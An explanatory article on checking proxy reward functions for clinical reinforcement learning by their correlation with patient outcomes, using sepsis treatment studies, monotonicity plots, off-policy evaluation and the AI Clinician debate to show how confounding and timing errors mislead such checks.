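# Validating a reward function by its correlation with real outcomes

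## Rewards, returns and what the check compares

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions. After each decision it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. It is easy to write for a board game, because the rules define winning, but hard to write for treating a patient, controlling a robot or answering a chatbot user's questions. In these harder cases, designers usually settle for a proxy reward, which is something measurable that stands in for the outcome people care about.

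An outcome check is one way to test a proxy reward. Researchers take recorded cases with known outcomes, calculate the reward each case would have received, and see whether the cases with more reward ended better. These checks matter most in settings like intensive care, where researchers can't freely try new treatment rules on patients. However, a reward that predicts outcomes well can still lead to bad decisions.

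### One patient over sixteen hours

Sepsis, organ failure caused by infection, is a standard example. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a clinician decides every four hours how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. Each treatment has five dose levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The state is the summary of the patient used to make the decision, and it is drawn from 47 measurements such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.

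The table shows four such decisions, in order, for an invented patient. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, is a score from 0 to 24 that rises as organs fail.

| Hours | SOFA score | Clinicians' action | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 9 → 10 | fluids, no vasopressor | −1 | 0 |
| 4–8 | 10 → 8 | fluids, medium vasopressor dose | +2 | 0 |
| 8–12 | 8 → 8 | less fluid, same vasopressor dose | 0 | 0 |
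| 12–16 | 8 → 6 | low vasopressor dose | +2 | +100 (survives) |

The whole record of states, actions and results is the patient's trajectory. The last two columns show its rewards under two different reward functions. At every step, the process reward gives one point for each point by which the SOFA score falls. The outcome reward gives points only at the end, +100 for survival and −100 for death. The survey *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports these two values from earlier sepsis work.

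The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. Here the process return is −1 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 3, and the outcome return is 100. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying the reward r_t at step t by γ^t, for some γ a little below 1, which makes the return Σ γ^t r_t. If γ = 0.99 and the first step is t = 0, this patient's process return is 2.92 and the outcome return is 97.0.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the recorded data. In intensive care, it combines many clinicians' habits, and researchers must estimate it from the records. The value of a policy is the average return that following it would produce across patients.

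The process return of 3 is the first SOFA score minus the last, 9 − 6, because the scores in between cancel. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) gives the discounted version. If Φ scores the patient's health and the reward at each step is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), the return over T steps is γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). Without discounting, a patient who goes from 15 to 12 also has a return of 3, despite ending in much worse condition, and one who arrives with a score of 2 and stays there has a return of 0. Even in this toy case, a higher return need not mean a patient at lower risk.

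### Why people add process rewards

Riachi and colleagues call outcome rewards simpler and less prone to misspecification, but such rewards are also hard to learn from. The sepsis histories in Gottesman and colleagues' data contain up to 20 decisions and one result, and the result doesn't show which decision earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Chance makes it worse. Xu and colleagues point out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best treatment. A single reward for survival or penalty for death also treats all survivors alike. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, object that two survivors can differ widely in complications, recovery and long-term prospects.

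Process rewards fill the gap and come from several sources. People write some by hand. One sepsis formula in Riachi and colleagues' survey combines the change in SOFA score, a term for a SOFA score that stays unchanged above zero, and the change in lactate, a blood marker doctors monitor in sepsis. Tan and colleagues learn their reward from discharge summaries, while Xu and colleagues have a language model write theirs as code.

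A process reward needs no such check if the designer keeps the outcome reward and adds a term of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. A theorem from 1999 guarantees that the best policy then stays the same, whatever Φ is. The SOFA and lactate formula does not have this form, as Riachi and colleagues note. Xu and colleagues keep the form but take mortality out of the reward and add a cost for treatment, so the theorem does not cover their reward either. Both rewards therefore have to be checked against data.

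### From rewards to a curve

The check starts by setting aside patients who will not be used to build or choose the reward. If a team writes twenty candidate rewards and keeps the one that best tracks survival in a group of patients, it has fitted the reward to those patients, even if it never trained anything on them. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses a workable split of 64% of stays for training, 16% for choosing among models and 20% for testing. No patient appears in more than one part, which matters because the same person can come back for a second stay.

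Researchers next compute each held-out patient's return, given what the clinicians actually did. Some, including Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, use a model's estimate of the expected return from a given state and action instead of the sum of rewards collected. The check is circular if the reward already contains the outcome, so Xu and colleagues leave rewards that include mortality out of their comparison.

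The return can also depend on length of stay. With γ = 0.95, a survivor's reward of +100 is worth about 74 after 6 steps and about 51 after 13, the average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data. A reward that adds a little for every stable hour has the opposite effect, raising the return for longer stays. In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), the average estimated return of an episode correlated with its length at −0.33 under the proposed reward and −0.31 under a reward for survival alone.

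The researcher then sorts the returns from lowest to highest, divides them into bins, and calculates the proportion of patients in each bin who died. The graph of these death rates is called the monotonicity plot, and it should fall from left to right if the reward is good. Each point needs a confidence interval. If 20 of 100 patients in a bin died, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%, so the true death rates of neighbouring bins could be out of order even when the plotted rates fall.

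The last step is a test for trend, usually the Cochran–Armitage test for deaths in ordered groups, which checks whether the share of deaths changes along the order of the bins. A small p-value supports an overall slope. It does not show that the curve falls everywhere, because a curve that drops steeply and then turns up at the end can also produce a small p-value.

### How the bins change the picture

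*On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019), a general analysis of this type of plot, reports that researchers mostly pick 10 or 20 bins out of habit. Using too few bins averages away a real bump in the curve, while using too many adds noise. The paper shows that the best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many patients justify about twice as many bins.

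Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted how often it rained against the forecast probability of rain for 86 days in Niamey, Niger. The same forecasts gave drastically different curves with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The 10-bin curve had a sharp spike caused by a bin that held few forecasts.

Thin bins tend to sit at the edges, because most returns cluster in the middle. If the lowest bin holds five patients and one of them died, the death rate is 20%, as before, but the interval now runs from about 4% to 62%, and one more death would double the rate. Raghu and colleagues found that their own curve did not fall steadily at low returns, and they attributed this to the small number of training examples there. That may well be right, and it also means that the plot is least reliable for the patients with the worst prospects. Bins with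 equal numbers of patients avoid the thin edges, but they group very different returns together in the outermost bins.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which merges neighbouring groups whenever they are out of order, so the user doesn't have to choose bins. This is sensible for weather forecasts, but the resulting curve is no evidence of monotonicity, because the method produces a monotone curve from any data.

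A formal test of shape is better, but its result can depend on the range tested. Cattaneo and colleagues warn that judging a curve's shape requires a confidence band covering the whole curve, not separate intervals around each bin. In their simulated example, a test of whether the curve decreases did not reject that shape on half of the range (p = 0.996) but firmly rejected it on the full range. A team that trims extreme returns before plotting could change its verdict in the same way.

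Monotonicity here is across patients, which is separate from whether the running total of rewards climbs steadily within one patient's stay. The running total for the patient in the table dips at the start and goes −1, 1, 1, 3, but the plot uses only the final 3. Conversely, if the reward is one point for every step alive, the running total climbs steadily in every trajectory, including those that end in death. The final total is then the length of the stay. In Raghu and colleagues' data, survivors spent 57.6 hours in intensive care on average and non-survivors 58.8, so this reward would hardly distinguish them.

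### Four claims

When researchers present a falling curve as support for a reward, they may have any of these in mind:

1. The return predicts the outcome.
2. The return predicts the outcome among patients who were equally ill to begin with.
3. The return ranks the available actions correctly: in a given state, the action it favours is the better one for the patient.
4. Maximising the return improves the outcome.

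The plot tests whether the reward predicts outcomes. A hospital would want to know whether patients do better, and prediction alone cannot establish that. For example, a reward could equal 24 minus the patient's SOFA score on arrival, with nothing added afterwards. It would predict death, because patients who arrive with more organ failure die more often. But no treatment can change it, so every policy gets the same reward and a learning system can learn nothing from it.

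Real rewards have the same problem in milder form. Confounding by severity is the distortion that occurs when the severity of a patient's illness affects both the outcome and the treatment or reward. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of very sick patients who receive fluids earlier than others and still do worse, so a careless analysis would attribute their worse outcomes to the fluids.

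Acting on an accurate prediction can do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest. The predictions are good because fast-growing tumours shorten life. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would help most. Those patients die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, so repeating the accuracy check after the change would give a better result.

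Comparing equally ill patients removes much of the distortion from severity, but a reward may still be based on a sign of recovery that treatment can produce without the recovery itself. Among these patients, those whose blood pressure returns to normal may survive more often because their circulation is recovering. A policy that maximises a reward for blood pressure can produce the same reading by giving more vasopressor. Gottesman and colleagues warn that rewarding only blood pressure targets could cause long-term harm in this way.

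To rank actions correctly, the reward has to distinguish a good outcome that resulted from a good decision from one the patient would have had anyway. Raghu and colleagues' model reflects this distinction by estimating the quality of the state and the quality of the chosen action separately, then combining them. A plot of death against the combined estimate can show a strong relationship even when nearly all the information comes from the state.

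Suppose the ranking is still right, at least in the recorded data. If it were right in every state, a policy that always took the top-ranked action would do no worse than the clinicians. We cannot establish that from the records, because they cover only the actions clinicians took and the outcomes when clinicians also made all the later decisions. A policy that maximises the return makes those later decisions itself, and may soon reach combinations of state and dose for which there are hardly any data.

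Gottesman and colleagues encountered this problem when they used survival as the reward. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Clinicians treat most such patients aggressively and many die, so the data linked aggressive treatment to death and contained no untreated patients for comparison.

A claim of improvement is therefore about a policy that nobody has followed yet. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of such a policy from data recorded under another one, called the behaviour policy. The basic method, importance sampling, multiplies each patient's return by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy, and then averages the results. This gives more weight to patients whose clinicians treated them as the new policy would have, and little or none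 to the others.

Few patients' treatment matches a policy across 20 consecutive decisions. For their learned sepsis policy, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 of 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight. The weights also correct for severity only as far as the recorded state captures it. The estimate is in the units of the reward used, so a high estimated process return predicts SOFA points. To learn whether fewer patients would die, researchers have to reweight the deaths.

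## Sepsis treatment: mortality plotted against expected return

Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality against expected return for patients whom clinicians had treated. They then estimated the expected return of a new policy and read the policy's mortality off the curve. Later sepsis studies used the same method to estimate how many lives their own policies would save.

### How Raghu and colleagues built the curve

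The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Raghu and colleagues selected 17,898 adults with sepsis, of whom 2,315 died in hospital. Each record ran from up to 24 hours before sepsis began to up to 48 hours after, and they divided it into four-hour windows. The actions were the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with the nonzero levels set at quartiles of the doses clinicians gave. The reward was +15 at the last step if the patient survived, −15 if the patient died, and zero at every other step.

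The curve tests whether the value a model assigns to a patient's condition and treatment partway through the stay correlates with survival. It can't show whether a proxy reward is any good, because this reward is the outcome itself.

The model was a large table. The team sorted patients' conditions into 1,250 clusters of similar measurements and learned one value, Q(s, a), for each cluster s and action a. They used SARSA, an algorithm named after the five things in each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. For every recorded step, it changes the table by the rule

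Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the change. The entry moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of what came next. Only the last step carries a reward, so the +15 or −15 first changes the values of final decisions and then, over many updates, those of earlier ones. Because a′ is the action clinicians really took next, the finished table estimates returns under the clinicians' own policy.

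The team then looked up the value of each four-hour decision for 3,580 held-out patients, marked the decision 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, and calculated the share of 1s in each bin of values. Mortality was higher at low values than at high ones. Each decision is a separate data point, so a patient with 18 decisions counts 18 times with the same outcome. Any confidence interval that treats those 18 points as independent will be too narrow.

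### From a value to a death rate

The table was not enough to evaluate two new policies learned by neural networks, because its value for an action assumes that clinicians make all the later decisions. The team therefore used doubly robust estimation, which corrects a model's prediction of the return with reweighted patient records. The better policy had an estimated value of 10.73, compared with 9.87 for the clinicians. On the curve, these values correspond to mortality of 11.2% and 13.9%.

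The abstract gives the reduction in mortality as up to 3.6 percentage points. That matches the difference between the top of the clinicians' error range (14.4%) and the bottom of the policy's (10.8%), the comparison most favourable to the policy. The central estimates differ by 2.7 points.

Raghu and colleagues drew the curve from the test patients, so its death rates had to average out to about 13.7%, the share of those patients who died. They were reassured that the clinicians' estimated mortality, 13.9%, was close to this figure, but the match can't show that the curve works for a policy nobody has followed.

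Other papers used the method anyway. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses it to convert values of 52.47 and 13.19 into survival rates of 84.4% and 81.3%. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* pairs values with death rates for seven learned policies. In *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a system that chooses among six treatments for the heart and circulation, the brain and the kidneys. They trained the system on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and also tested it on 4,390 patients from Amsterdam.

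| Study | Clinicians: value | Clinicians: mortality | Best learned policy: value | Best learned policy: mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | 9.87 | 13.9% | 10.73 | 11.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 13.19 | 18.7% | 52.47 | 15.6% |
| *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* | −0.0294 | 14.5% | 0.2307 | 11.3% |
| Tan and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | 9.08 | 16.27% | 21.73 | 9.95% |
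| Tan and colleagues, Amsterdam | 7.74 | 21.89% | 12.95 | 17.34% |

### Values that cannot occur

The mortality columns all look believable. The value columns need checking first, and a footnote in Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 paper shows how. If the only rewards are +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the average stay is T steps, a policy with death rate m has a value of about

V ≈ γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m)

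In their data, γ was 0.95, the average stay was 13 steps and mortality was 21%, so the clinicians' value was about 30. If nobody died, the value would be about 51, so an estimate near 50 implies almost no deaths. Some of their model-based estimates were around 70. Even with no deaths, the formula gives 70 only if the average stay falls to about 7 steps. Gottesman and colleagues put the required stay at fewer than 6 steps.

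The ceiling is approximate because stays vary in length and discounting favours short ones. If half the patients stayed 6 steps and half stayed 20, the average would still be 13, but the value with no deaths would be about 55, which is still far below 70.

Under the same formula, a policy could appear to save lives merely by shortening stays. If mortality remains at 21% but the average stay falls from 13 steps to 8, the value rises from 30 to about 38. Converting that value back into mortality while still assuming 13 steps gives 12.5%. The apparent improvement of more than eight percentage points would come entirely from discounting the outcome over fewer steps.

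Wang and colleagues' 52.47 is harder to check because their reward has more parts. They followed patients for 24 hours in two-hour windows. The final reward was 25 points if the patient survived and −25 if the patient died. At each step, the reward also included one point for each one-point drop in the SOFA score, up to two points for falling lactate, and a small penalty for any remaining organ failure.

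A survivor gets 25 points for surviving, so reaching 52.47 requires more than 27 points from SOFA and lactate in one day. If a patient recovers completely from a SOFA score of 8, they earn 8 points. If their lactate also falls by 1 mmol/L at each of the 11 changes between windows, they earn 2 × tanh(1) per change, or about 16.8 points in total. That brings the patient to 49.8 before penalties, and they would have had to start with a lactate of at least 11, when a normal level is below about 2. An average of 52.47 across all patients, including those who die, is almost certainly an overestimate.

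The size of the gain is just as odd, because the estimated value rose by 39 points, while raising survival from 81.3% to 84.4% is worth only about 1.6 points of final reward. The curve converted an implausible value into a modest, plausible improvement in survival.

One likely cause is that Wang and colleagues took the value from the learning system's own estimates. A system that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. Raghu and colleagues limited this by penalising estimates outside ±15, the range their rewards allowed. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of 44,894 stroke records, found that such estimates were 5 to 131 times too high. It also cites earlier work in which such estimates ranked policies poorly, with a rank correlation below 0.3. Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the return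 of a fixed policy, reached 0.89.

### Why the curve can change under a new policy

If the reward depends only on survival, an accurate estimate of a policy's expected return determines its death rate, apart from the effect of length of stay. This may no longer hold when the reward also includes process rewards, because a policy can then increase its expected return without saving more patients.

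In the multi-organ study, Tan and colleagues gave 0.125 points for each one-point fall in SOFA and up to 2 points for a fall in lactate, so one large fall in lactate counts as much as a 16-point fall in SOFA. As with a reward for blood pressure, a new policy might earn these points in patients who still die. The learned policy's value on MIMIC-IV was 12.65 points above the clinicians'. Six or seven extra large falls in lactate per patient could produce that gap with no additional survivors, yet mortality estimated from the clinicians' curve would still be lower.

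Reading the curve at the average expected return can also make a policy that helps some patients a lot and harms others look better than it is. Suppose mortality is 0% at a return of 15, 12% at 10 and 40% at 5. If every patient has an expected return of 10, mortality is 12%. If half have 15 and half have 5, the average is still 10, so the curve still gives 12%, but mortality is 20%.

In Tan and colleagues' results, the curve also differs between hospitals. On MIMIC-IV, from a single medical centre in Massachusetts, the clinicians' policy had a value of 9.08 and mortality of 16.27%. In Amsterdam, one of the comparison policies had a similar value, 8.70, but an estimated mortality of 20.12%. The reward function was the same in both places, but the patients and the clinicians' habits were different. A new policy would change those habits even within one hospital.

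### A timing error that leaves returns unchanged

All these calculations assume that the dataset pairs each action with the condition that led clinicians to choose it. Four-hour windows make this difficult. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at 08:20, a nurse starts a vasopressor at 08:30, and the pressure is normal again by 09:00. The average pressure between 08:00 and 12:00 will look almost normal. If the dataset takes both state and action from that window, the state already includes the drug's effect, and the patient appears not to have needed the drug.

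An outcome check can't detect this. If the reward depends only on the patient's condition, the return doesn't use the recorded actions. For the invented patient whose SOFA score fell from 9 to 6, moving all the actions down one row would leave the process return at 3 and the outcome return at 100, so the monotonicity plot would be identical. A plot of learned values, like Raghu and colleagues', might change a little, but mortality would probably still fall as the learned value rises if most of the information about survival is in the states. However, the policy depends on estimates of which action works in which state, and those could change a great deal.

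*Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026), published in npj Digital Medicine, examines this error using sepsis as its case. A vendor's summary of the paper, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, reports that misalignment led to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states and affects over 80% of the existing literature. The paper's remedy is to shift the actions relative to the states. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses this kind of alignment, in which the state summarises everything up to the end of one window and the action is the treatment given in the next.

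The shift keeps the treatment's effects out of the state, but it can create the opposite error. In the example, the state now comes from 04:00 to 08:00, when the pressure was still normal. The drop at 08:20 falls in the same window as the vasopressor, so it looks like a result of the drug.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens. They studied 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin and identified each case where clinicians raised the dose after a high glucose reading or lowered it after a low one. The median delay was 14 minutes for high readings and 8 for low ones. Even with the shifted alignment, regular time windows reversed the order of reading and dose change in more than 70% of cases, so the reading appeared to result from the change it had prompted. Wider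 windows made the problem worse.

### A simulated trial of resampled data

Frost and colleagues tested whether such errors harm patients by running a trial on 30 virtual people with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies. The reward reflected how dangerous the patient's blood glucose was, with a large penalty if it became extreme enough to end the episode. The time between insulin decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours.

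The team first trained a reasonably competent policy to act as the clinician and recorded 10 million steps of its treatment. They kept one copy of the data with its original timing and made others with a decision every ten minutes, two hours or four hours. On each copy they trained three kinds of learning system, one of which simply imitated the recorded decisions, and repeated the training 50 times. They then tested the resulting policies on virtual patients not seen in training.

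Both systems that tried to improve on the recorded treatment succeeded with the original timing. With four-hour windows, all three systems did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than systems trained on the original timing.

Fitted Q-evaluation overestimated the returns of policies trained on two-hour or four-hour windows. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline, but the policies matched the baseline at best. It was fairly accurate for the original timing. The likely reason for the overestimates is that the evaluation used the same distorted data as the training, so actions rated highly in training were also rated highly in evaluation.

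The trial was about insulin, and its decision times did not depend on how ill the patient was. Real clinicians return sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the effect may not be the same size in sepsis. But the practice it tested is common. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data into regular intervals, and 45 evaluated their policies only on past records.

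Shorter windows may help. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. Policies with one-hour and two-hour windows did best overall when the learning system used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour, but the pattern changed under another training setup. These results are estimates from past records, and estimates of that kind failed in the simulated trial.

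Collecting more records in the same format may not help. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves this for a single decision. If a dataset gives the same record to two patient histories with different importance-sampling weights, it may not determine the new policy's value, however many patients it contains. This can happen with four-hour averages, because a brief, dangerous drop in blood pressure can produce the same average as a steady, slightly low reading.

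### Checking how much data supports an estimate

Before converting an expected return into predicted mortality, researchers should check how many patients the estimate depends on. Sun and Tang report the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. It is 1,000 for 1,000 equally weighted patients, but close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight.

These estimates also mostly describe patients who left intensive care quickly. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, the roughly 25 patients whose treatment matched the learned policy stayed for an average of 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 of 3,855 patients, who stayed for an average of 6 windows.

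The same team also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. One of their estimators, a weighted form of importance sampling, ranked it above all the others, including the clinicians' own. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had received neither treatment, and those patients were at lower risk to begin with. Converting the policy's estimated value to mortality would have produced a forecast that withholding treatment saves lives.

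Comparing several estimators can expose further problems. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy seemed better than the clinicians' under an estimator that relied partly on a model, but the advantage disappeared under one that did not. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports values of 9.18, 17.80 and 18.42 for a single policy from three estimators. The policy scored slightly higher than the clinicians under all three, by 0.30 to 0.66. But the clinicians' value ranged from 8.60 to 17.76 depending on the estimator, so a mortality curve built from one estimator's values would give a meaningless death rate for a value from another.

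*Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. With some combinations of reward and evaluation method, random policies beat the learned ones. Random and no-treatment policies are therefore useful negative controls for the whole procedure, including the mortality curve. If either appears to save lives, the death rate calculated for the learned policy is not evidence that the learned policy would save lives.

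## Sepsis treatment: agreement with a policy and confounding by severity

Curves of mortality against return test a reward or a learned value. Researchers also commonly test the learned policy, by asking whether fewer patients died when clinicians happened to give the doses it recommends. They usually present the answer as a dose-difference curve. For each four-hour window, they subtract the recommended dose from the dose the patient received. They then average these differences over the patient's stay and plot mortality against the average. If the policy's doses are the best ones, the curve should be U-shaped, with the lowest mortality at a difference of zero.

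### The AI Clinician's curve

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used this curve to support the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. They trained it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, with 25 dose combinations to choose from and a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. They tested it on about 79,000 admissions to other American hospitals, where mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

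The team also estimated the policy's value by importance sampling. In the test hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. The formula that links value to mortality when survival is the only reward gives a rough check on these figures. The discount factor was 0.99, and if stays in the test data were about as long as in the training data, they averaged about 14 windows. On that assumption, 56.9 corresponds to mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital, while 84.5 corresponds to mortality between 1% and 2%. For the policy to achieve that, better dosing of two treatments would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths.

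### The same curve from random doses

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's five authors, had drawn dose-difference curves for their own sepsis policy and found the expected U shape, with the lowest mortality where the dose difference was zero. They then drew the same curves for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Those curves looked much the same, and for vasopressors the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable.

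The no-treatment policy always recommends zero, so the gap is the dose the patient received. Clinicians give higher doses to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. Any policy would get the same result if its recommendations were close to zero on the scale of the graph.

Most recommended doses are small. The nonzero dose levels are quartiles of the doses clinicians gave, and a few patients get doses far larger than the lower levels. In the AI Clinician's data, half of all nonzero fluid doses were below about 180 mL per window, while the graph ran to 1,200 mL in each direction. If a patient received 1,000 mL in one window, the gap between the given and recommended doses is 1,000 mL when the policy recommends nothing, and still above about 820 mL when it recommends any dose from the lower two levels. Only a recommendation at the top level moves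 the patient's point far on the graph.

Gottesman and colleagues considered using dose levels of equal width, but nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest few levels, leaving very little data on the sickest patients. They advised against using the curve altogether and preferred to have clinicians review the recommendations.

### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) applied the same objection to the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A patient who received 800 mL more fluid than the system recommended may have been sicker from the start, so the curve cannot show that the extra fluid did harm. They also found that the curves differed between the two datasets. In MIMIC-III, receiving much less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality. In the test hospitals,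 patients who received as much as 1.2 litres less than recommended seemed to do no worse.

Their other main objection was to the estimated values. The AI Clinician's developers had built 500 versions of their model, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues blamed importance sampling. If a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death counts in full against the clinicians but hardly counts against the AI Clinician if it would have treated that patient differently.

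The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug policy looks good only because the method evaluates it on the healthiest patients. They denied that this explains the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give and so differs from the no-drug policy even more than clinicians do. This is a fair answer to the simplest form of the complaint, but it does not show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were as ill as the rest, which a comparison of their outcomes requires.

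The developers responded to the differing curves by pointing out that the MIMIC-III test group had only 3,417 patients, with few at the extremes, and that doctors still disagree about whether restricting fluid is harmful. They also raised a flaw that the critics had missed. The curve uses average gaps, so a patient who gets a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. When they redrew the graph with the total absolute gap, it looked different. But the total grows with the length of the stay and the size of the doses, which both tend to be greater in sicker patients, so the new graph still mixes severity with disagreement.

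The reply described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, far from ready to recommend doses for patients. It also reasonably objected that Jeter and colleagues had not reproduced the system, because their version used one-hour windows and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and found an error that pushes its recommendations towards more treatment. In one cluster of similar patients, clinicians usually gave a little fluid and no vasopressor. Of the patients treated this way, 148 survived and 13 died. The AI Clinician instead recommended 848 mL of fluid plus a vasopressor, because all six patients who had received this survived. But if the two treatments were equally good, there would still be about a 60% chance of all six surviving.

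The developers had tried to prevent this by limiting the system to actions that clinicians took fairly often, but the cut-off was only five recorded uses. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 clusters where the recommended action was rarest. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the AI Clinician recommended a vasopressor in 87. One of these patients was recovering well from heart surgery, and doctors were already removing excess fluid.

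### A worked example

Ji and colleagues explain the appeal of never treating patients by imagining a hospital where everyone is either healthy or sick. Adding numbers to this example shows how a harmful reward can pass an outcome check and a useful one can fail it.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 800 mild cases and 200 severe ones. Treatment cuts mortality from 5% to 2.5% in mild cases and from 60% to 40% in severe ones. Clinicians treat 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones.

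| Group | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Mild, untreated | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| Severe, treated | 180 | 72 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All treated | 260 | 74 | 28.5% |
| All untreated | 740 | 48 | 6.5% |

In total, 122 patients (12.2%) die. Treatment helps both kinds of patient, but the treated patients die more than four times as often as the untreated because 180 of the 260 treated patients are severe cases.

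We can consider three rewards. The first subtracts a point for treating, the second adds a point for treating, and the third is the negative of the patient's initial severity.

| Reward | Mortality at the higher return | Mortality at the lower return | Mortality if a policy maximises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for treating | 6.5% | 28.5% | 16% |
| +1 for treating | 28.5% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Minus initial severity | 4.75% | 42% | anything from 10% to 16% |

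The reward function that penalises treatment passes the check, because patients with higher rewards die less often. But a policy that maximises it treats nobody, so 40 mild and 120 severe patients die. Mortality is then 16%, which is worse than under the clinicians. The reward function that rewards treatment fails the check, but a policy that maximises it treats everybody, and 20 mild and 80 severe patients die, a mortality of 10%.

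The severity reward gives every policy the same return, as does a reward based on the SOFA score at arrival. Yet it separates survivors from patients who died better than the other rewards do. In a random pair of one survivor and one patient who died, it gives the survivor the higher return 78% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 70% for the penalty. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of current sepsis models, arguing that they predict death without identifying the patients whom treatment could save.

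The agreement check does just as badly. Mortality was 6.5% among patients whose treatment matched a policy of treating nobody, 12% for a policy of treating only severe cases, and 28.5% for a policy of treating everybody. If the whole hospital followed each policy, mortality would be 16%, 12% and 10%, respectively, so the check ranks the policies in reverse order.

### Comparing patients who were equally ill

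If the researchers know each patient's severity, they can run the check separately for mild and severe cases. Treated patients die less often in both groups, at 2.5% against 5% for mild cases and 40% against 60% for severe ones. The reward for treating therefore passes in both groups, and the penalty for treating fails. The severity reward is constant within each group, so the check can't evaluate it.

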